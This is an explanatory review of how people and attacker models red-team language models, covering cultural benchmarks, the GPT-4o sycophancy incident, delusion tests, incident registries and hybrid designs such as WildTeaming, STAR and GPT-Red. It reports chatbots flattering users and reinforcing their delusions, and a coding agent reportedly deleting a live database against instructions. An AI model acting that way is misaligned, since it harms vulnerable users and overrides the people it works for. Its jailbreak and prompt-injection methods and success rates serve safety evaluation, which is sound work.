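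In other studies, models produced the material and local people checked it. For *XL-SafetyBench*, a model with web search proposed harms and customs particular to each country. A second model screened the proposals, and two native speakers ranked them and could reject invalid ones. For *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), models wrote safety training data about Southeast Asian cultures, and 32 native speakers each reviewed 100 samples. They rated about 80% as high quality. Another 12% had correct safety labels but awkward writing, and 8% were poor in both respects. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes slipped into Thai or English.

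These results show that models can write usable prompts about many local subjects, at least in languages with enough training text, so a blanket claim that they lack cultural knowledge is hard to defend. But the reviewers mostly accepted, ranked or rejected what a model had written. If the model never produced a particular local insult, the reviewers wouldn't see it, and a high approval rate wouldn't show that it was missing.

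Choi and colleagues found that when a user directly described a plan that broke a local custom, the ten leading models pointed out the problem 83% of the time on average. When the same detail was part of a larger task, the figure fell to 50%. Models may therefore fail to use information they have about a custom unless the prompt draws attention to it, and an attacker model asked specifically about local taboos might do fairly well. The 83% probably overestimates models' local knowledge in general, though, because a model found the customs used in the test.

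A blind test could count the harms that only native speakers or only a current model identified, provided neither was given a list of harms beforehand. Researchers would need to repeat it in several languages, because a model that does well in Korean may do badly in Burmese.

### Too few people, and the cost to them

Several of these teams turned to machines partly because they couldn't find enough qualified people. Anyanwu and colleagues used machine drafts for Yoruba for this reason. They had only two annotators per language, although around 42 million people speak Yoruba. Speaking the language isn't enough. Choi and colleagues required annotators to have a degree, relevant expertise and at least 15 years of living in the country. They acknowledge that these annotators may not represent every view in their country. For example, someone with a degree from the capital may not know what people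 say about migrants in a border town.

The people who know an insult best are often its targets, and writing about it can distress them, as it did the Korean students from regional universities. When few people can do the work, organisers may have to ask the same ones repeatedly, and those who agree may feel responsible for their whole community.

Using existing records, such as fact-checks or forum posts, can spare people from writing new material about their own mistreatment. Someone who knows the place still has to read the results. The people who made the records may also get nothing in return. Cuevas and colleagues didn't pay the fact-checking organisations, because the data were public, but they argue that anyone using the method on a large scale should help fund the organisations.

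## Harms that no test category yet describes

Native speakers can point out a local harm that a developer has overlooked. Other harms are not yet on any list, because they appear only once many people use a new product. Until someone builds a test for such a harm, people and attacker models will mostly target older ones.

### From a new harm to a test

Take chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes. A developer gets from the first case to a working test in five steps:

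1. The harm appears in use. A man with a strange theory talks to a chatbot for weeks, and its answers keep confirming the theory.
2. Someone notices the pattern and names it. This could be a tester, a relative or a journalist.
3. The developer adds the name and a definition to its harm taxonomy.
4. People or an attacker model write prompts for the new category.
5. The developer updates the judge and checks that it flags the new harm.

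Using models instead of people makes the writing much faster. Anthropic describes a tool called Bloom that uses a model to generate test scenarios for a behaviour the researchers name. The company used it to build tests for four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy", and ran them on 16 models. Planning, refining and generating the tests took a few days.

Updating the judge can be quick too. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 real conversations in which chatbots had misbehaved and sorted the problems into ten categories. Three commercial filters flagged 10% to 49% of the conversations. Three general language models, given the new categories, flagged 75% to 90% with few false alarms. The language models had an advantage in this comparison, because they could read a whole conversation at once and the categories came from the same incidents. A developer would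 still have to check the judge, since Alloula's team found that judges often keep applying the idea of harm they learned in training.

Replacing people with models can lengthen the delay at other points. An attacker model is unlikely to write about a harm that people began discussing after its training data ends. A fixed list of categories has a similar effect. SIRAJ, a system described in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), writes all its tests for AI agents from seven risk categories, which include leaked data and lost property but not emotional dependence on the agent.

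The people whom a model replaces might also have noticed a new harm early. As an invented example, suppose it takes 150 days for someone to name a harm, 30 to agree on a definition, 40 for people to write the prompts and 20 to update the judge, for a total of 240 days. A model that writes the prompts in three days cuts the total to 203. But if the human writers would have noticed the harm 60 days sooner, keeping them would have cut it to 180. Noticing a harm can easily take longer than writing prompts about it, and in that case faster writing saves relatively little time.

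### Where dataset builders get their categories

The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* show how definitions of harm get into test data. The researchers invited 76 people behind public red-team datasets and related papers, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

Participants who reused data usually adopted its definitions of harm. Two took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, and another used a dataset with 14 ready-made categories. A fourth took a definition of offensive language from the classifier that scored the answers. Some also narrowed what they reused. One kept mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought false news about celebrities was less serious. Few questioned the definitions, although one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their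 labels.

People who wrote new datasets typically chose categories from established taxonomies. One team building a dataset about stigma asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

Four participants collected people's interactions with models. One found an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, then grouped the users' attempts into six types of risk. Another fixed 22 categories before the sessions began. The researchers conclude that preset categories may miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the data can include them but depend more on the judgement of whoever sorts the data.

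This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study describes only one participant working this way and doesn't report whether any of the six types was missing from existing taxonomies. Real conversations also don't help if an old filter selects them. A third participant, who studied real chats, picked out harmful examples with OpenAI's moderation tool and a safety classifier, so a harm that neither tool recognised would have been left out.

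Nineteen of the 22 ran only single-message tests, which can't reveal a harm that builds up over weeks. None had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

The sample is mostly academic. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, although the researchers invited 16 people from companies. University researchers usually can't see a company's complaints or usage logs, so they have more reason to reuse public data. Teams inside companies may work differently.

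### Microsoft's testers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Its members report that safety benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", so the benchmarks are little help when a model gains an ability that raises new risks. The team then explores the ability and helps define the new category of harm.

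For example, the testers thought that newer models might be more persuasive than older ones. They connected a model to speech software and showed that the system could hold a spoken conversation designed to scam someone. They came up with the test by asking what the model could now do.

In other operations, testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who said they intended to self-harm. The team was also writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and the possible effects on the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

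They also argue that testers need emotional intelligence, and suggest that testers ask themselves, "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" A tester can feel uneasy about an answer before anyone has a name for what is wrong with it. They add that testers must be able to step away from disturbing answers when needed.

The team uses automation heavily for other work. Its open-source tool, PyRIT, writes variations on prompts, runs known attacks and scores simple cases. It can also repeat a prompt many times to estimate how often a failure occurs.

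This is testimony from experienced practitioners, not a controlled result. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count how many new categories came from people and how many from tools, and they report no findings from the conversations with distressed users. They also have an interest in showing that their team and their tool are useful. Still, the paper appeared in January 2025, so at least one human team was testing how chatbots treat vulnerable people before the public controversy over flattering and delusional chatbots.

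### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

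OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release:

| Check | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

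OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI went ahead with the release because a user trial had good results, and later called this "the wrong call".

User feedback may have helped cause the problem. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A user trial was a poor way to catch the mistake because people often like being flattered.

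An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if the update harmed all of them, the average would hardly change.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, people noticed something that the tests had missed, and the company released the update anyway.

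Sycophancy was already a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had identified it in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The delay was therefore between naming the harm and testing for it. An attacker model could have helped most at that stage if someone had asked it to write the prompts. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that automated writing caused the failure. The experts who sensed a problem were trying out the model as users would, not writing attacks.

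The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. The company returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Users, families and journalists drew attention to a more serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Between June and August, *Rolling Stone*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported on users who had developed delusions or had breakdowns during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites the Human Line Project, a support organisation that had documented almost 300 cases, and at least 14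 deaths linked to serious ones. These are reported cases, so they don't show how common the harm is or how often the chatbot caused it.

The first tests relied on invented users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) lists two from 2025. In August, Tim Hua published an experiment in which a model played users with psychosis. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench used simulated conversations and a judge model. So once the press had described the harm, people could use models to build tests for it within months.

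OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests on October 27, about seven months after the emails. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company mapped possible harms, measured them partly with real conversations, and had outside experts review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or giving other advice.

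OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows what the missing tests could have revealed. The company ran them on the August 15 version of GPT-5 and the updated October 3 version. The figures are the share of answers that the judge did not rate as unsafe.

| Category | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
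| Threatening harassment (older test) | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Instructions for self-harm (older test) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model did worst in the two categories that had no test when it came out, partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The later scores may also look better than users' experience, because OpenAI trained the model towards the definitions that the judge applied. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the October version, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

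Evidence from real conversations took longer to appear. In March 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. It found that messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, or someone declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. DelusionEval followed in August 2026, about 17 months after the emails to OpenAI. It uses 589 conversation histories drawn from the transcripts of 18 users. Each history ends with a user's message, the model being tested replies, and a judge checks the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour.

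Short prompts can miss this harm because it can become more common as the conversation gets longer. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history and 41.1% of the time when the history was 350 messages longer. GPT-5.4 did much better than older OpenAI models on delusions, with delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But newer or larger models weren't consistently safer in every category.

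The eighteen people in DelusionEval can't represent everyone at risk, and its judge agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. The tested model continues a conversation that another model began, so it might never have reached that point by itself. Moore and colleagues suspect that simulations would struggle to produce such personal conversations, but they didn't compare the two kinds of test on the same models.

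Some answers are hard even for people to classify. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes a reviewer who said that GPT-5 "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". A judge limited to yes or no could record only one of these effects.

### Removing writers or not listening to users

Human red teams missed these harms too. People had red-teamed GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, and OpenAI's experts tried the April 2025 update. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that failing to find a type of risk through red-teaming doesn't mean the risk is unlikely.

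Human testers would likely miss a harm like delusions. Many play malicious users, while the people who suffered this harm weren't attacking anything. Tests also tend to be short. The experienced red-teamers in the 2024 comparison with automated attacks had half an hour per request, whereas some users talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks. Hiring more people to write prompts in the old categories probably wouldn't have helped.

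Earlier warnings came from people who paid attention to users. In 2020, OpenAI employees looked into Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology, because its customers often became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet in early 2025 the company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not for signs of psychological distress.

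In both of these cases, most of the loss seems to have come from failing to listen to users and to worried staff. Removing human writers would still take away one group who might notice a problem or reveal one without meaning to. When outside red-teamers tried ChatGPT's more humanlike voice in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often, and at the end some told it, "I'll miss you." An attacker model pursuing a list of harms would have had no reason to express such attachment. The new voice led OpenAI to study users' emotional wellbeing for the first time. The study found that the voice made no difference, but that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

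Listening to users has to mean more than counting their ratings. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret may give it a thumbs-up. The complaint may come from his family, and complaints tend to come after the damage. OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, also mentions more ways for users to test models before release. A company could do all of this and still have a model write the attacks.

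### Categories from incidents and real use

Some recent systems take their categories from records of what has gone wrong, as the Anecdoctoring project took its attacks from fact-checks. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents, many from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Their ten categories include unsettling conversations and bad guidance for vulnerable people. They attributed 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model and 15% to deliberate abuse, so a test that imitates only attackers would miss most of what they found.

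Reported incidents give a biased picture, however. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for harm to the company running the chatbot, which was usually damage to its reputation, and a company can keep an embarrassing failure private. A list based on past incidents can also be out of date. Their collection came out in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and none of its ten categories is sycophancy.

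For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for incidents involving AI agents. They merged duplicate reports into 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Ninety-two of the records involved no attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm. In one of these incidents, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

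The researchers then checked InjecAgent, an existing set of 1,054 tests, against the registry. All the tests involve an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces (the parts of a system where things can go wrong). Red-teamers are also using the registry's records of real failures as starting points from which a model can write new scenarios.

The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. Its contents also depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from a single website.

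Usage data could reveal failures that never become public. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose a way for a developer to decide when to stop testing. The developer runs the system on tasks drawn from expected real use, checks each result for failures, and compares any failure with those already seen. After each task, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. Like the Good-Turing estimate, it uses the rate at which new kinds appear, but its limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every task and stops at any time.

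The calculation works like a bet. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure on a task is below 1%. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and gains 1% after every task without a new kind of failure, but loses nearly everything when one appears. If the true chance were still 1% or more, the gambler would have at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 takes about 300 tasks in a row without a new kind of failure, and is good evidence that the chance has fallen below 1%. The full method combines many bets of different sizes and starting times, so that an early failure doesn't ruin the test. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than the Good-Turing methods the researchers compared it with.

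Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures. If a product handles a million tasks a day, a 1% limit could still allow up to 10,000 of them to fail in a way that testing never revealed.

The method also needs a person or program to recognise each failure. Li, Hays and colleagues allow for a judge model that makes mistakes, as long as people correctly label some of the results. But in April 2025, labellers who counted only help for malicious users as failure would have passed flattering answers, and the estimated chance of an unknown failure would have kept falling.

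## Designs that combine people and models

Red-teaming consists of several jobs: choosing the harms, inventing ways to attack, writing the prompts, deciding which conversations to pursue and judging the answers. A hybrid design divides these jobs between people and models, and that division largely determines what the design misses. For instance, if a model selects the conversations people read, people will rarely see a harm that the model doesn't detect.

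### Recombining people's tactics

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, took jailbreak tactics from ordinary users and had a model reuse them. The procedure has five steps:

1. A moderation tool picks out suspicious messages from two public collections of chat logs. The researchers send these to a lightly safety-trained model and keep the roughly 16,850 that draw a harmful answer.
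2. The researchers read about 200 of the messages and describe 35 tactics.
3. GPT-4 looks for these tactics in all the messages and names any others it finds. A program groups the duplicates, which leaves 5,688 clusters.
4. An attacker model rewrites a plain harmful request using a random selection of tactics.
5. Filters discard attacks that have drifted off the subject or become harmless.

The team used harmful requests from HarmBench to compare WildTeaming with PAIR, in which a model revises its own attacks. The variety score in the table is the average of the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different working attacks in 30 tries.

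| Target model | Measure | WildTeaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Requests with a successful attack | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | Variety score | 88.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 | Requests with a successful attack | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4 | Variety score | 60.1% | 44.9% |

The two methods succeeded on about the same share of requests, but WildTeaming was much better at finding several successful attacks for each one. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so the gap between the methods is more useful than the success rates.

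Jiang and colleagues also say that users' messages contain a richer set of tactics than automated attacks do, but the evidence for this is weaker. The chat logs produced about 35 times as many clusters as a set of PAIR attacks, but they also contained 42 times as many prompts. The logs therefore had fewer clusters per prompt, but this doesn't show that PAIR is more varied, because new clusters become rarer as a sample grows. A fair test would count the clusters in samples of equal size.

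The researchers then used the method to write safety training data. They trained a small Llama 2 model on general data plus 200,000 examples of four kinds: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, plain innocent requests, and innocent requests that look like jailbreaks. They also tried leaving some kinds out.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that worked | Jailbreaks that worked | Innocent lookalikes refused |
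|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. Training only on harmful examples made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The full mixture avoided both problems without reducing the model's general abilities.

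The 1.7% figure is probably too optimistic, because the jailbreaks in that test also came from WildTeaming. On a separate set of jailbreak templates, the success rate fell from 66% to 14%, which is still a large improvement and a more believable one.

This design exposes few people to harmful material. The researchers read a couple of hundred messages, and the users had written theirs anyway. It also keeps much of people's inventiveness, because thousands of users supplied the tactics. But it is much less useful for finding new harms, because GPT-4 wrote the harmful requests from 13 existing risk categories and the moderation tool had already removed any message it classified as harmless. The researchers also used only single messages, so they couldn't collect tactics that take a long conversation.

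Other projects divide the work similarly, including Anecdoctoring, which turns fact-checked rumours into attacks, and the extension of the Adversarial Nibbler image prompts. These projects can apply people's ideas far more widely than people could by hand, but they need people to keep supplying new ones.

### Assigning people to areas of harm

People who choose their own topics tend to cluster around a few. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to prevent this by having a program write each red-teamer's instructions. The program, which isn't a language model, randomly fills in a template with a rule to break, a level of aggression, and a use for the chatbot, such as entertainment. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also names a demographic group to target. The red-teamer then chooses a topic and talks with the chatbot, usually for more than ten turns.

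Two other people read the conversation and rate whether the chatbot broke the rule. If the attack targeted a group, the raters normally belong to it. Medical professionals rate medical conversations, and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs. When the two ratings are far apart, a third person reads both raters' reasons and adds another rating. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

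Whether raters belonged to the targeted group made a difference for hate speech. Those who did judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for those who did not. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another, neither of which fits with 41% for both rules.) Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice.

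Weidinger and colleagues also had members of the targeted group carry out half of the attacks on it, expecting them to know the relevant insults better. They found no significant difference in success between members and outsiders. This is some evidence against the idea that writing attacks requires local or personal knowledge. But the experiment was in English and used broad labels for race and gender. An outsider may know the best-known stereotypes about a group but not an insult used in one Nigerian city.

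The random instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except for three groups where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. The researchers also found that the chatbot treated some combinations of race and gender worse than its results for race and gender separately would predict. If participants had chosen their own topics, they might not have produced enough attacks on each combination to show this.

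But people covered only the areas they had been assigned. The researchers compared samples of conversations from STAR with conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. A program sorted the conversations by content into 20 clusters. About 30% of the users' conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's. Another 426 of the 3,165 user conversations were in a cluster about software and images, where STAR had none. Some of this difference was deliberate, because STAR was testing particular rules, and the program may have sorted partly by style. Even so, test conversations spread evenly over a list of harms can differ greatly from the failures that users encounter.

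STAR doesn't reduce people's exposure to harmful material. People wrote every attack, and at least two others read each one, for a total of at least 16,720 readings. Many of these readers saw abuse of their own group. The researchers paid people by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and let them rest or opt out. A team could spare the writers by giving the same random instructions to an attacker model, but the raters matched to the targeted groups would still have to read the results.

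### Suggestions from a model

In another design, a model proposes attacks and a person decides what to send. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. The target was a shopping assistant that might recommend something dangerous or make up a product's specifications. Each student attacked it for 12 minutes with help from models and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first.

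When the student had help, they described a shopper and a product, and a model suggested three messages. The student could send one of these, edit one or write a new one. A second model then pointed out possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted a report.

With the suggestions, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack, up from 2.5. The class as a whole had already tried every kind on the researchers' list without help, so the suggestions added variety only for individual students.

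Some of the increase may have come from how the students judged the answers. Students decided whether their own attacks had worked, and in the session with help they saw the second model's opinion before deciding. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time in the session without help and 12.9% in the session with it. Park and colleagues plausibly suggest that the students learned from the suggestions, but the students may also have become quicker to count an attack as successful. The researchers recommend that experts judge such conversations without knowing which session they came from, which would settle the question.

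The students relied on the models. The second model flagged 275 of the 310 answers, and the students chose the same category of failure as the model for 264 of those. They counted only 51 successful attacks, but they submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted not spending much time "actually thinking about it" when working with the AI.

The suggestions also influenced what students wrote. Six described being drawn towards the model's approach, including one who said, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." This is a risk for any team that employs people for their originality. If testers see the model's ideas first, their own may become more similar, and the team ends up with two versions of the same attack. Asking people to work alone for the first half of a session would be an easy precaution.

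The helper models and the target all came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, so they might also have shared blind spots. The students' exposure changed only slightly. About half of them sent only suggested messages, so they didn't have to invent harmful ones, but they still had to read every answer.

A smaller study, the persona study by Deng and colleagues, suggests that people add value by editing what a model has written. Practitioners who kept editing the model's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person made nine further edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. This doesn't prove that editing causes success, because people may keep editing an attack that is going well and start a new persona when one is going badly.

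One practitioner also said that most of the prompts the model had rewritten sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members speaking. They could serve as a starting point, but someone who knew the group would have to rewrite them.

### Letting an expert take over

Experts are expensive, and much of their time goes into unproductive conversations. ARES, a tool from the British AI company Faculty described in *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke 2026), has models hold the opening conversations. An expert names a topic, and one model writes a varied set of opening questions. Another plays the red-teamer in a conversation with the target. A third scores each conversation on criteria such as how accurate, detailed and usable the dangerous information is. The questions that led to high scores then guide the next round. The expert sorts the conversations by score and can take over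 any of them at any point.

Faculty tested ARES with seven biology experts from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The experts attacked two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, with the order balanced. They held a median of five conversations per session by hand, some as long as 50 messages, and generated hundreds with ARES.

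The experts' risk scores were generally higher with ARES, though not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase, for both models, was in how readily the target helped with something dangerous. Much of that increase could come simply from holding more conversations. If 2% of conversations contain a dangerous answer, an expert who holds five has about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.98⁵), while a tool that holds 200 has about a 98% chance of producing one. The extra conversations help a developer find out whether such an answer exists, but the higher scores don't mean the target has become more dangerous.

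Clarke, who works for the company that made the tool, urges caution because the sample was small. Clarke also reports that manual work was still better for creative or subtle lines of questioning, and that the experts had mixed confidence in the automatic scores.

The scores determine which conversations the experts read. If the scoring model wrongly rates a conversation as harmless, it will probably stay at the bottom of the list, and the next round of questions will move away from it. An expert could partly correct for this by reading a random sample of low-scoring conversations in each session.

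The tool also changes what experts are exposed to. They write fewer opening questions, but the list shows them the worst answers first. In biology, this may be mostly a problem of keeping dangerous information secret. If a team used the same tool for child abuse or suicide, an expert could spend almost the whole working day reading the most disturbing conversations out of hundreds.

### Inviting people to attack a finished defence

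People can also test the finished system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The company writes rules for what is and isn't allowed, models use the rules to produce training examples, and the filters learn from those examples. Outsiders then try to get past the filters.

In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts on an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. People did get past an updated version in a public demonstration in February 2025. So the model-written training data produced a strong defence, but people were still needed to find where it failed.

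Anthropic has continued to use human red-teamers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the filters, credits red-teamers organised through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

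People volunteer for such a challenge, and they attack subjects that the organiser has picked. That probably makes the work less distressing than a job in which an employee can't refuse a topic, but it also means that the challenge tests only the listed dangers. In the 2025 work, an automatic grader checked whether each answer covered a minimum number of expected topics, so an answer that was harmful in some other way wouldn't have counted.

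Results from OpenAI suggest why a developer shouldn't rely only on attacks written by models. The company trains its models to resist attacks from GPT-Red and similar attacker models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of planted instructions. In the company's own test, which uses automated attackers, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth. The other test used 1,810 attacks from an arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where people compete to mislead AI agents. In that test, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell to about a third, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

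Both are real improvements. Counting over 15 attempts slightly understates the second, but if all the scenarios were equally hard, the failure rate per attempt would still have fallen only to between a quarter and a third. The two tests also use different scenarios, and some competitors may have had help from models. Still, the gap most likely exists because the model improved most against attacks like those it had trained on. OpenAI partly guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that wrote none of the training data. Testing with attacks written by people is a stricter form of the same check.

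### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides the work fairly clearly between people and models. Company staff decide what to test first, based on what they expect a new model to be able to do, and outside experts then refine or widen the list. After the testing, staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and turn the results into automated tests they can repeat on later models. Models produce examples and attacks in large numbers.

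The company said it didn't leave invention to models because automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks first among the four things OpenAI's outside testing achieves.

By July 2026 OpenAI had GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. An early version also found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after further training. OpenAI still calls human red-teaming critical, but now says it can't supply the "volume and diversity" of attacks that training requires, a change from 2024, when it was automated attacks that lacked diversity.

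These statements are compatible if people are better at finding new kinds of harm and models are now better at finding varied attacks for a known goal.

It is hard to tell how much of the work people still do. In the summary of its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-card time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single card about 80 years. The summary also mentions expert humans and external testers but gives no hours for them. The summary of the Astra card likewise lists internal and external testing and new rounds of automated attacks, but not the amount of each.

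The percentage of attacks written by people wouldn't explain much, because people might write 1% of the attacks and still be the first to find 30% of the kinds of failure. A system card would be more useful if it reported how many distinct failures people found first and how many hours they spent. Readers could then see whether human testing was still finding failures that the automated search had missed.

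The red-teamer's job may also be changing. Park and colleagues interviewed four industry practitioners, one of whom said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." The practitioners wanted to know when an attacker model's strategies had last been updated and whether its prompts were varied enough. One worried that the prompts would "converge upon averages". But a person who spends the day supervising attacker models has less time to talk to the target model and notice something odd.

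### Does combining always help?

People and models together do not always do better than either alone. In the Crucible records, users who mixed scripts with manual work succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who used only scripts (76.9%).

Mulla and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best approach may be a hybrid, in which people think of a strategy and a program tries variations. They may be right, but their success rates don't show whether mixing methods helps or hurts, since users probably mixed them on the challenges they found hardest.

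Adding human testers to a team's usual automated search can't reduce the number of failures found, as long as the team keeps both sets of results. Splitting a fixed budget between the two can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 30 kinds of failure for $10,000 and 22 for half that. People paid with the other half find 12, six of which the model also found. The total is 28, fewer than the model would have found with the whole budget. If only two of the people's 12 had overlapped with the model's, the total would have been 32.

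The result depends on the overlap, which most studies of hybrid designs don't measure. These studies also rarely include all the comparisons a team would need to choose a design.

| Design | Compared with people alone? | Compared with models alone? | Was the cost equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | No | Yes | It counted queries, not the cost of finding the tactics |
| STAR | Only with earlier collections | No | No |
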